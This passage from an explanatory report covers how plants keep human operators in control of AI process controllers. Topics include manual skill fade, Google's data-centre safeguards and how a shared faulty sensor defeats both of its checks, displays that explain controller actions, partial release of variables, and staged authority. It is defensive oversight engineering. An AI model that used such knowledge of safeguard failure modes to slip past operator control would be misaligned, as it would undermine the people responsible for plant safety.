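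τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

The averages across all the experiments were:

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All three are statistically significant, but they measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the effects are. The loss that Manzey and colleagues considered weak scored −0.82, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that manual performance fell by a third.

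Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found less of it with more automation, four found no relationship and two found more. The researchers counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, which mixes what people knew with what they did.

### Does the danger begin with advice?

The meta-analysis also identified a critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. In the six of 18 experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after operators returned to manual control. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions helps operators keep track of the situation, so those who no longer choose are less prepared to take over.

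Recommending an action already crosses this boundary. Evonik's COMPAS recommends settings, as Google's system did in 2016, so both were on the riskier side even though people carried out every change. If the boundary is in the right place, going from showing operators the predicted purities to telling them to choose 94 °C matters more than letting the AI system enter the value itself.

However, the evidence for putting the boundary there is thin. The figure of −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both of which used AutoCAMS. In the experiment with four groups, students who received recommendations returned to manual control about as well as those who received only a diagnosis, and the loss appeared only when the aid carried out the actions. The other experiment compared only a diagnosis aid and an execution aid, so it can't show which step between them caused the loss.

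Studies of wrong advice support the boundary better. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft. An aid told some pilots only where the ice was, and told others how to respond as well. Wrong information made both groups perform worse, but it did more harm when it came with a recommendation. Moving a plant from displaying information to recommending actions may therefore make bad decisions more likely, while the loss of manual skill may become a problem only when the system starts to act.

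Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the same simulation to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. In the introduction to their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues report that people with the veto aid coped better when the automation failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But later in the paper, they cite the experiment as agreeing with their own finding that automatic execution makes the return to manual control harder. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile without separate results for each measure.

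A veto could plausibly encourage checking because it removes the incentive to hurry. When the aid needed consent, students could start the repair sooner by clicking quickly, but the veto aid always waited for a fixed time. Manzey and colleagues say this difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret. A busy operator might not use the countdown to check.

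### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

Most of the participants in these 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four experiments used anyone else, such as pilots or air traffic controllers. None of the four found a significant loss of situation awareness or worse performance when participants returned to manual control, although not all of them measured both. Small studies often miss real effects, so this is weak evidence that professionals are unaffected. Still, the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes almost entirely from people who had learned their task within hours or days.

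Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report a test with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer helped the crews carry out test procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual work. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure.

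Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was in a valve, and the computer that helped the crew kept working.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, when it should have asked what the readings were.
- The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure performance when nothing went wrong, so it could not show a trade-off.

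The first objection is the most important for an AI controller. If the computer keeps working, nobody has to take over its job, and the computer may well help the crew deal with the valve. The experiment therefore offers little reassurance about plants where the AI system might suddenly stop.

Automation still matters when operators have to handle faults in the process itself. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes failures of the automation's hardware or software from wider failures in which the automation may work as designed. For instance, a faulty sensor may give it wrong data, or it may keep running without detecting a broken component. Skraaning's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation followed its design but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. A milder example is a controller that hides a fouled heat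 exchanger by opening a steam valve. Most laboratory experiments use a simpler failure, in which the aid stops or gives a wrong answer.

The objection about situation awareness is also strong. An operator may know that a relief valve's position is important without knowing that the valve is open. Even a good measure of awareness could not replace watching people take over. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

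The operators' ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, show that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, and this trend was clearer (p < 0.01) than the improvement in situation awareness (p = 0.05). Experienced people can misjudge their own performance, but they may also notice that they are losing track before it causes a measurable mistake.

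With only eight crews, the lack of a detected effect on performance is hard to interpret. A simple comparison of two conditions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference were at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences for individual crews, which would be a very large effect. Each crew also worked under every condition, so by the third or fourth they may have been expecting something to fail.

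The slides describe other studies from the same research programme, which are also inconclusive. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers found 17 cases where crews had probably lost track of what was happening, and had experts examine them. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But all the crews worked with the same degree of automation, so the researchers could not compare them with crews who did more of the work themselves.

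In a 2002 study on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect performance during failures, awareness or workload. The participants were licensed operators according to one slide, but mostly engineers according to another. They worked alone and did not have to use the automated system.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered their critics in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. They are right that nobody has convincingly shown the lumberjack effect in experienced crews doing realistic process control. But their experiment doesn't show that the effect is absent, because they never took the automation away. A better test would give experienced operators an AI controller for weeks, switch it off without warning during an upset, and measure how long they take to steady the plant.

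The Halden programme in Norway has moved in that direction. Skraaning describes small experiments, with one operator at a time, on how the wider kind of automation failure affects performance and what might help operators cope.

Students may be adequate substitutes for expert operators for some purposes. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports research for the US nuclear regulator in which the experimenters adapted the tasks so that students and experts faced comparable mental demands. It concludes that students can help to identify safety concerns related to workload. However, it leaves automation to future research, and its findings on workload may not apply to manual skill. Someone who has run a column for 20 years could have much more to forget than a student, or could forget it much more slowly.

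### How quickly manual skill fades

Refineries had suspected for years that advanced process control (APC) was making operators less skilled. Dave Strobhar, the human factors engineer who described the broken cooler belt, recalls in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023) that some companies, on this suspicion alone, switched their controllers off for a week at a time to give operators practice. To test it, the Center for Operator Performance, an alliance of companies and universities that Strobhar founded, commissioned a study from James Henry at Lamar University in Texas.

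Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a distillation column that separates butane from heavier liquids. The students then ran the column with APC on for different lengths of time before running it by hand again. After one week with APC, they had lost about 10 per cent of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent. Students who used APC for up to six weeks did no worse than that.

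These figures come from Strobhar's interview, which does not give the number of students or explain what counted as accurate. Most of the loss came in the second week, which is a little odd because people usually forget fastest at first. If the groups were small, chance could easily have produced this pattern.

It is also unclear how much of the loss APC caused. Strobhar describes the students as not having to interact with the process for two weeks, and they might have forgotten just as much on holiday. To separate the effect of APC from that of two weeks without practice, Henry would have needed a comparison group that stayed away. Operators in a real plant remain in the control room, watch the column and deal with other equipment, which could preserve some of their skill.

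Strobhar expects operators to show the same pattern with different numbers, because that is what usually happens when researchers test both students and operators. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the students were novices who still made many mistakes after training. Two weeks without practice could matter much less for an operator who has controlled the same column by hand for ten years.

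If the pattern holds, the time since an operator last ran the process by hand matters more than how many years the plant has been automated. A refinery that has used APC for years would lose little more operator skill by replacing it with AI, because most of that skill would already be gone. At the butadiene plant at Yokkaichi, by contrast, operators worked the two valves by hand until 2022. The team's plan to return to normal operation if necessary depends on people who remember how to adjust the valves, and staff who have joined since may never have learned.

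Strobhar quotes an operator who said that "APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse". A good controller behaves like an experienced operator on every shift, which helps a plant whose veterans are retiring. But a new operator who has always had its help may be unable to manage without it.

### Ways to keep operators in practice

Switching the controller off is the most direct way to give operators practice, and in 2023 Strobhar thought it was probably the only method available. It is also expensive. Suppose a controller brings in €1 million a year, and four crews share the work equally in 12-hour shifts. The table compares three schedules.

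| Controller switched off | Annual cost | Practice for each crew | Longest gap between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week in eight | €125,000 | 42 hours every eight weeks | At least seven weeks |
| One hour in every shift | €83,000 | 3.5 hours a week | A few days |
| One hour a week for each crew | €24,000 | 1 hour a week | About a week |

The first schedule is the worst by the Lamar figures, even though it costs the most, because operators would get plenty of practice and then lose most of the benefit within two weeks. Short, frequent sessions would suit such rapid loss better, and Strobhar suggests an hour per shift might work. But nobody yet has the data to choose an interval, and an hour a week may be too little to regain what an operator has lost.

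A sensible manager will switch the controller off for manual practice on a quiet day, but operators are most likely to need the skill during a process upset. Any mistakes they make while practising will also affect real product.

A simulator avoids both problems. It can reproduce a blocked valve during a storm as often as necessary while the real column keeps running under automatic control. It can also give wrong advice on purpose, so operators get the early experience of failure that protected students in the second AutoCAMS experiment. That benefit lasted for a session of about two hours, and how often operators would need a reminder is unknown.

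However, a simulator trains operators well only if it models the plant accurately. If the real exchanger is fouled and the simulated one is clean, operators will learn the wrong response. The engineers who maintain the controller will probably also have to keep the simulator up to date.

Short exercises are cheaper. An operator might watch a brief video during a shift or answer a question such as what to do if the reflux pump failed. Chemical Processing's *Operator Performance Takes Center Stage* (2008) reports that the Center for Operator Performance's first research project evaluated decision-making exercises. Such exercises could plausibly help operators remember what to do, but they are less likely to preserve the feel for how far and how fast to move a valve, which is closer to what the AutoCAMS execution group lost.

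Strobhar also wants better displays, because engineers design most APC screens for other engineers. If operators could see what the controller was doing and why, they might keep learning about the process. In 2023 the centre planned to test whether simulators, short exercises and new displays could reduce the loss that Henry had measured. Until such tests produce results, plants have to choose between these measures based on cost and on which skill they most need to protect.

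Systems can also hand tasks back and forth with operators during normal work, depending on how busy the operators are. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies of this adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. But operators may still lose their manual skills, because a system that takes over whenever they are busy would let them practice only when the work is easy.

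### When nobody can run the process by hand

In some plants, operators could not take over however much they practiced. Strobhar says that some batch plants, which make products in separate lots, have such complex automatic systems that operators accept they cannot run the plant by hand if the system fails. They stop production and wait for a repair. A batch plant can often do this and lose only one lot. Strobhar doubts that a large continuous plant could shut down every time its advanced controller failed.

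Frequent shutdowns would also be dangerous, because each one leads to a start-up. If Amoco's tenfold incident rate for start-ups applies to each day, four extra one-day start-ups a year would raise a plant's annual risk by about 10 per cent. An operator who can keep the process going by hand, even badly, may therefore be safer than one who has to stop it.

There is often a holding state between full production and a shutdown. Operators can put many distillation columns on total reflux by stopping the feed, returning all the condensed vapour to the column and taking no product out. The plant earns nothing from the column in this state, but the column stays hot and fairly steady while engineers repair the controller. Putting a column on total reflux is a much easier skill to maintain than holding two product purities by hand, and a crew can practise it on a simulator in an afternoon. A simpler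 automatic controller that takes over by itself would be better still, since it would not depend on operators remembering the procedure.

In a plant under direct AI control, the operator's most important skill is recognising when to stop relying on the controller. Someone who can't run the process by hand may hesitate to stop it, because stopping means lost production and a risky restart. Managers can make the decision easier by agreeing in advance on the conditions that require a stop, such as two temperature sensors whose readings differ by more than 3 °C.

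Many companies may not know whether their operators could still run the process manually. They can find out by switching the controller off in a simulator, without warning the crew, and timing how long the crew takes to reach a steady state. If the product would go off specification after 40 minutes and the crew needs an hour, manual control is no longer a real fallback, even if the plant's procedures list it as one.

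## Design choices that keep operators in control

A crew that needs an hour to steady a column by hand can't be the main protection against a bad AI controller. Designers therefore limit what the controller can do and give operators displays and controls that help them understand it and step in.

### One action through Google's eight safeguards

Google's data centres have the best-known set of limits on an AI controller. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms without giving code or thresholds, so the following is a simplified reconstruction:

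```
IN THE CLOUD, every 5 minutes
  read the sensors
  for each possible action:
    discard it if confidence is low
    discard it if it breaks a constraint set by operators
  send the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use

ON SITE, continuously
  if an operator has left AI control:         use the rules
  else if the link to the cloud is down:      FAILOVER
  else if a reading breaks a constraint:      FAILOVER
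  else if a new action breaks a local limit:  reject it
  else:                                       carry it out

FAILOVER
  move gradually to a neutral state
  hand control to the rules
```

Suppose a cooling plant has three pumps. Each moves 60 litres of water a second at full speed, and the flow is proportional to the speed. The chiller needs at least 100 litres a second. The pumps are running at 80 per cent, which gives 144 litres a second, and slowing them to 60 per cent would save electricity. The AI system's neural networks predict a flow of 108 litres a second at the lower speed, and their predictions differ by only about 3 litres a second, so the action passes the confidence test. The predicted flow is also above the operators' minimum of 100 litres a second, so the cloud software sends the action to the site.

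But one pump has failed since the cloud software read the sensors. The local control system has the current pump status and calculates a flow of 2 × 60 × 0.6, or 72 litres a second. The action fails this second check, so the local system rejects it. The second check helped because it used newer information; repeating the first check on the old readings would have approved the action.

Rejecting the action still leaves the flow below the minimum, because two pumps at 80 per cent deliver only 96 litres a second. Continuous monitoring detects the shortfall and starts the failover. If the neutral state is full pump speed, the local system raises the speed by one percentage point every five seconds to avoid a sudden change. The flow is back above the minimum after 20 seconds and reaches 120 litres a second after 100 seconds. The conventional rules then take over. A slower transfer would be gentler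 on the equipment but would leave the chiller short of water for longer.

Without the communication check, the site might follow the last instruction it received for hours after losing contact with the cloud. Operators can also leave AI control at any point in this sequence, and their override takes precedence over any AI action.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting uncertain actions | Unfamiliar conditions in which the networks disagree | Networks that agree on a wrong prediction |
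| Checking constraints in the cloud and on site | Actions that break a known limit | A limit that nobody wrote down, or a false reading that both checks use |
| Communication checks | A lost connection | A working connection that carries wrong data |
| Continuous monitoring | Breaches that occur after an action has passed the checks | Slow deterioration within the limits |
| Failover to a neutral state | A controller that breaks a constraint | A fault that makes the neutral state unsafe too |
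| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes as control passes over | Emergencies that need a faster change |
| Rules as a backup | Loss of the AI controller | Situations that the rules don't cover |
| Human override | Problems that only a person recognises | Problems that nobody notices |

### A bad sensor can defeat both checks

If two checks each miss 5 per cent of bad actions, and their misses are independent, only 0.25 per cent of bad actions get past both. But suppose that 1 per cent of bad actions come from a faulty sensor on which both checks depend. Neither check can catch those, so the combined miss rate is:

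0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0125

That is five times as high, and the shared sensor accounts for four-fifths of it. Adding a third check or continuous monitoring would barely help if it relied on the same sensor.

*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes a measurement that can fail at the Burnaby refinery, whose cracker controller has more than 100 variables. The refinery uses a temperature to estimate how much light material remains at the bottom of a column, and a gas chromatograph corrects the estimate. When the chromatograph is offline, an operator has to remove the correction by hand. Otherwise, the model predictive controller keeps using the wrong estimate, and data quality checks may not flag it. If the estimate reaches a limit, the controller will move other variables to solve a problem that may not exist.

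A better check uses physics to compare readings from different instruments. In the data centre example, water that flows at 100 litres a second and warms by 5 °C carries away about 2,100 kilowatts of heat. If the servers draw only 1,700 kilowatts, the readings can't all be right. The true flow might be 81 litres a second, well below the minimum. The comparison gives the operator a reason to check the instruments, although it doesn't identify which one is faulty.

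### Why the safety system stays separate

An independent safety system has its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the equipment. Gamble and Gao don't describe any of the eight mechanisms as such a system. In the pump example, a separate flow switch could shut down the chiller at 80 litres a second even if the flow meter, the local controller and the cloud software were all wrong. Separation also makes maintenance easier, because engineers can retrain the AI system every month without changing or fully retesting the shutdown logic.

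A good safety system doesn't make it acceptable to relax the controller's limits. The expected rate of accidents is roughly:

accidents per year = times the safety system is needed per year × chance that it fails when needed

If a safety system fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and a plant needs it once every ten years, the plant can expect one accident every 1,000 years. If a poorly limited AI controller pushes the plant to the shutdown threshold five times a year, the plant can expect one accident every 20 years, even though the safety system is as reliable as before.

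### What narrow limits cost

Google accepted smaller savings in exchange for a narrower operating range. The size of that sacrifice depends on how energy use changes with the setting. Near the best setting x*, energy use often follows a smooth curve:

E = E_min + k(x − x*)²

If the controller may cover only a fraction f of the distance from the old setting to the best one, it achieves this share of the possible saving:

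1 − (1 − f)²

Moving half the distance therefore brings 75 per cent of the saving, and moving a quarter of it brings 44 per cent. Tight limits can reduce the saving by less than an operator or manager might expect, because the last few degrees add the least. But if the saving rises in a straight line until the equipment reaches a physical limit, moving half the distance brings only half the saving.

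Suppose the full range is worth €1 million a year, and widening the limits from half the range to all of it would cause one extra €1 million outage every three years, an average cost of about €333,000 a year. The wider limits would bring in only €250,000 more a year on the smooth curve, so the plant should keep the narrow ones. On the straight line, they would bring in €500,000 more a year and be worth the risk, as long as the outages endangered nobody.

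A controller that rejects uncertain actions collects no data about them, so its confidence in an action may stay low even if the action is excellent. To address this, the controller in the commercial building trials deliberately tried some uncertain actions within its limits. Trying them improves the model but gives operators more unexpected actions to interpret.

### Showing operators what the controller is doing

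Operators can find a controller's actions puzzling even when it stays within every limit, and the screens that came with early MPCs did little to explain them. The lecture slides *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, reproduce a refinery controller's page for a single temperature, which shows the current value, several predicted values, the limits and more than a dozen other settings. A separate page has a table of how strongly each adjustable variable affects each controlled one. An operator who wanted to know why the controller had just cut the feed would have to combine numbers from several such pages.

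Guerlain and colleagues called their replacement the MPC Elucidator. It opens with an overview that summarises the controller and highlights problems. Each variable has a small symbol showing its value against two sets of limits, the operators' own and the engineers' hard limits. The symbol also shows whether the controller is set to maximise the variable, minimise it or hold it at a set point, and whether a valve is fully open or closed. Graphs show recent trends, and a what-if function lets operators preview changes.

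This design addresses two problems that lead operators to switch controllers off. The symbol makes a clamped variable easy to spot by showing the gap between the operators' limit and the engineers' limit. The preview helps with moves that seem to go the wrong way. In the earlier example of a two-feed column, an operator tightened the load limit and the controller unexpectedly cut feed A. A preview would have shown the cut in advance.

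Guerlain and colleagues presented the Elucidator as a case study, which is weaker evidence than an experiment comparing operators with and without it. Plants adopted it less widely than its designers had expected, according to Elnawawi's industry contacts, even though users had helped shape it. The designers recognised that some symbols might be hard to decode, and that one kind of picture might not be practical for all the relationships in a large controller.

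Elnawawi and colleagues later tested a coloured map on two incidents at the Burnaby cracker. Each row of the map is a variable, and time runs from left to right. The colour shows whether the variable was free to move, at its upper limit or at its lower limit.

In the first case, the controller had cut the feed. Only about 30 of the 108 variables had changed colour during the period, which narrowed the search, and one of them was the steam supply to a column further down the line. The controller had been raising the steam for several hours to boil off light material. When the pressure difference across that column surged, the controller cut the feed to relieve it. Someone looking only at the feed end of the unit could easily have missed the cause.

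The second incident is a stronger argument for explanatory displays. Over about 14 hours, the controller repeatedly lowered the reactor temperature to keep the pressure difference across a catalyst valve above a safe minimum. Below that minimum, hydrocarbons could flow backwards into the regenerator and possibly cause an explosion. The variable that normally protected the valve had reached its limit, so the controller used the next cheapest one, the temperature. The falling temperature looked like a malfunction, and an operator who saw nothing else might have switched the controller off while it was preventing the backflow.

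The researchers worked out both explanations afterwards, with help from the plant's engineers. The map can probably save an engineer a lot of time. However, the researchers collected only informal feedback on it and didn't run a formal usability study, so it's unclear whether an operator could use it during a live upset.

### Transparency tests with nuclear crews

Human factors researchers use the term "automation transparency" to mean letting operators see what the automation is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested it in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator.

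The first two experiments made local automation visible, including interlocks, controllers and automatic programs for individual components. The results appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. In the third, a computer took over carrying out procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the researchers did not find this benefit.

The reason is unclear because the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how the screens presented it. The dedicated displays may have been part of the problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that results varied with factors including how well designers had built the extra information into the main displays. An AI system that adjusts a whole plant resembles the procedure computer more than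 it resembles a single interlock, so Skraaning and Jamieson's third result is probably more relevant.

The wider evidence is more encouraging. Across the 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. But more than half of the experiments had military settings, and only one had a nuclear setting.

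Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, warn that revealing all of an advanced system's workings would almost certainly overload operators. Some automation can safely stay invisible. For example, a car's electronic stability control corrects a skid without showing drivers how, and they have little need to know.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing presumed the software was fail-safe and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see or understand.

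Skraaning and colleagues don't offer a general rule for telling the two situations apart. A sensible test is whether anyone would have to intervene if the automation received a false reading. By that test, an AI controller that sets a column's temperature should be visible to its operators.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people who could choose how much to see, a possible way to avoid overload, used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. Greater transparency did improve accuracy. A well-designed standard screen may therefore be more useful than a menu of options.

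### When an explanation raises trust but not judgement

Explanations should help operators accept sound actions and refuse bad ones, rather than persuade them to accept more of both. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. Transparency also made them depend on the automation more.

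Explanations can improve an operator's overall accuracy while making the operator more likely to accept bad recommendations. Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is bad. Without explanations, an operator accepts 80 per cent of the good recommendations and 30 per cent of the bad ones. With persuasive explanations, the operator accepts 95 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones. The share of correct responses rises from about 80 to 92 per cent, but twice as many bad recommendations get through. If a bad recommendation can ruin a tank of product, the explanations may have left the plant worse off.

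Some experiments show trust rising faster than understanding. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a transparency model that the US military developed. One test found a compelling increase in trust but only small improvements in situation awareness. Across the tests, performance did not reliably improve as people received more information. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) note in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* that much earlier research links transparency to higher trust, but that extra detail can also increase workload and distract people from critical information.

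A better measure of an AI system's explanation is how many planted errors operators catch in a simulator with and without it, not whether they say it makes them trust the system.

Giving people the relevant facts before the recommendation may work better than explaining the recommendation afterwards. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online volunteers to decide whether a space probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Some first looked at the weather, the positions of navigation satellites and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed flight path. Everyone recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's.

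The experiment had two phases, each with 90 participants. The AI was always right about the flight path in the first phase but right only 60 per cent of the time in the second, when it failed under a condition the researchers kept secret. Without having to understand the algorithm, people who saw the background information first made better decisions both before and after they received the AI's advice. They were also better at recognising when the AI would be wrong, and their trust matched its reliability more closely.

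The volunteers were beginners with unlimited time, so the benefit may not be the same size in a control room. But the idea is easy to copy. An AI adviser could show the current feed rate, the weather and any recently replaced sensors before it recommends 94 °C. Under direct control, the operator's normal screen could show today's feed rate beside the range the controller was trained on.

### Letting operators adjust the algorithm

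People may not need a full explanation of how an algorithm works if they can make small corrections to its output. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people were significantly more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, even though they had no information about how it worked. The participants' forecasts also improved.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the weather and the time of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. They knew the algorithm was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. One group could either use its predictions unchanged or work without seeing them. A second group, if they chose to use the algorithm, could change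 each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and a third could change predictions as much as they liked. Some people in each group also saw graphs of how the algorithm used each piece of information.

People were again significantly more likely to choose the algorithm when they could make small changes. The graphs had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A little control seems to work better than an explanation for getting people to accept an algorithm.

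It is less clear that people's changes improved the algorithm's predictions. Sixty-eight participants beat the algorithm, and all but one of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can correct its shortcomings. But small random changes would also beat the algorithm almost half the time, because they are about as likely to reduce its errors as to increase them. Between 100 and 188 people could see and change the predictions, so the success rate was between 36 and 67 per cent, a range that includes what chance alone would produce.

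The participants also chose only once whether to use the algorithm, before they made any predictions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people will try an algorithm than of whether operators would keep using it after watching it make mistakes for a year.

In a plant, the equivalent would be a trim that lets the operator shift the AI's set point by up to 0.5 °C. On the smooth energy curve described earlier, if running 4 °C away from the best temperature uses 4 per cent more steam, a 0.5 °C error uses only about 0.06 per cent more. That small increase is worth accepting if the trim persuades operators to leave the controller on. The trim must stay inside the safety limits, and the screen should show it so that the next shift knows why the correction is there.

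Operators can also have influence earlier. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could choose the model and its parameters were more satisfied and made fewer changes to the results. They were often good at avoiding the worst model, though they did not always pick the best one. Google's operators have a similar role when they define the safety constraints. They know which conditions have caused trouble before, even if they can't calculate the most efficient setting.

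### A single off switch or partial release

When a trim isn't enough, such as when a reflux valve is sticking, the operator needs a way to take back control. An off switch returns the whole process to manual control or to simpler rules, and the operator can use it without knowing what has gone wrong. Partial release lets the operator take back selected variables while the AI system keeps the rest. It leaves less to run by hand during an upset, but the operator must first work out which variables to take.

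Partial release is also harder to design than it looks, because the variables affect one another. Suppose an AI system controls the temperatures at the top and bottom of a column by adjusting reflux and heat. Each extra unit of reflux cools the top by 2 °C and the bottom by 1 °C. Each unit of heat warms the top by 1 °C and the bottom by 2 °C. A disturbance makes the top 3 °C too warm. With both variables available, the AI system adds two units of reflux and one of heat, which brings both temperatures back to target.

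Suppose the operator has taken over the reflux and is holding it steady. The table shows the results for a controller designed to minimise the sum of the squared temperature errors.

| Arrangement | Change in heat | Top error | Bottom error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls both variables | +1 | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| AI off, before the operator acts | 0 | +3 °C | 0 °C |
| Reflux released, and AI plans with it fixed | −0.6 | +2.4 °C | −1.2 °C |
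| Reflux released, but AI plans as if it could still move | +1 | +4 °C | +2 °C |

The last arrangement is worse than switching everything off because the AI system adds heat to balance an increase in reflux that never happens. The software must therefore remove a variable from the controller's plan as soon as the operator takes control of it. Even then, the heat moves in the opposite direction from before, which could surprise an operator who expected the rest of the controller to work as usual.

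Each released variable also reduces what the controller can achieve. As Elnawawi and colleagues explain, an MPC can actively hold only as many controlled variables at their limits as it has adjustable variables still free to move. Before an operator confirms a release, the screen should show which target the controller will give up. Skraaning lists automatic systems working against each other among the failures that nuclear operators may face, and a badly designed partial release could create that problem.

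Plants should let operators either release individual variables from the AI's control or switch the whole controller off. Partial release is best for a local fault that the operator understands, such as a sticking valve. If the whole controller is behaving strangely and nobody knows why, the operator should switch it off, because looking for the right variable to release wastes time.

### What an override needs in order to work

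An override prevents harm only if the operator notices the problem in time, chooses the right action and has something workable to fall back on. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

P(success) = P(notices in time) × P(acts correctly, having noticed) × P(fallback works, after a correct action)

If each of the three steps in an override, including noticing the problem in time, has a 90 per cent chance of success, the override succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If the operator notices only half of the problems in time, success falls to about 40 per cent, and improving the button cannot raise it above 50 per cent. Operators are less likely to notice the mistakes of a very reliable controller, so plants with such controllers should put more effort into alarms that prompt operators to check.

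The 737 MAX accidents show how the second step can fail. Pilots could counter the software by adjusting the aircraft's stabiliser by hand, but they had no way of knowing that the software was active.

The fallback control deserves as much attention as the off switch. When an operator turns off an MPC, the basic loops can hold the last set points, which is fine for a steady column. If a storm is cooling the plant, those set points may be wrong within the hour, and somebody will have to keep changing them. Google's conventional rules are a stronger fallback because they can run the cooling plant without a person choosing each value.

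Fallback rules can also go out of date. If a data centre adds servers and pumps while the AI system is in control, nobody may notice that the rules no longer suit the building until the rules have to take over. The commercial building trials avoided this by alternating daily between the AI and the rules. A plant that doesn't want to give up so much of the AI's benefit could run its fallback rules for a few hours each month and after every major equipment change.

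Even when an override control works, using it can be a mistake. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Courts differ greatly from control rooms, and operators usually learn the results of their decisions much sooner. But the paper offers a theory that could apply to both. If only experts overrode the algorithm, overriding it would make a person look like an expert. Less skilled workers would then have a reason to override it even when the algorithm was more likely to be right.

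Managers could give operators an incentive to intervene by praising them for it, or by treating an operator who never does as unnecessary. Punishing overrides that turn out badly would instead encourage operators to leave a faulty controller on. It would be better to record why the operator intervened, then use a simulator to estimate what the controller would have done. Without that comparison, an override that prevented a serious upset can look needless, because the upset never appears in the plant's records.

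## Extending a controller's authority in stages

Narrow limits and a tested fallback reduce the damage a bad AI controller can do, so a plant can let a controller act before anyone knows exactly how reliable it is. Plants usually give the controller no authority at first, then add a little at a time as evidence builds up.

### From simulation to wider authority

No standard defines the stages, but a typical sequence has five. The last two columns of the table show one sensible way to divide the approvals, though plants could use another.

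| Stage | Evidence it yields | Who approves the next stage | What sends the controller back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the controller runs a model of the plant | How it handles faults too dangerous to try for real | Engineers who did not build it | A model that cannot reproduce the plant's past behaviour |
| Silent running: it reads live data and records what it would do | Whether it copes with real sensors, and where it disagrees with operators | Process engineers and operators from several crews | Conditions that the simulation left out |
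| Advisory mode | Why operators reject its recommendations, and what the accepted ones do | The operations manager, with operators and safety engineers | Repeated rejections for the same reason |
| Direct control of a few variables in a narrow range | How it responds to the results of its own actions | The same people, after reviewing every intervention | A serious mistake, or too many small ones |
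| Wider authority | Performance in more seasons and with more feeds | The same people, separately for each new variable or range | The same, plus any major change to the plant or the model |

CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, where simple set-ups allow quick changes, then running more realistic tests with real control hardware. The AI system should reach the production plant only after those tests. Yokogawa's three steps at Yokkaichi were largely similar.

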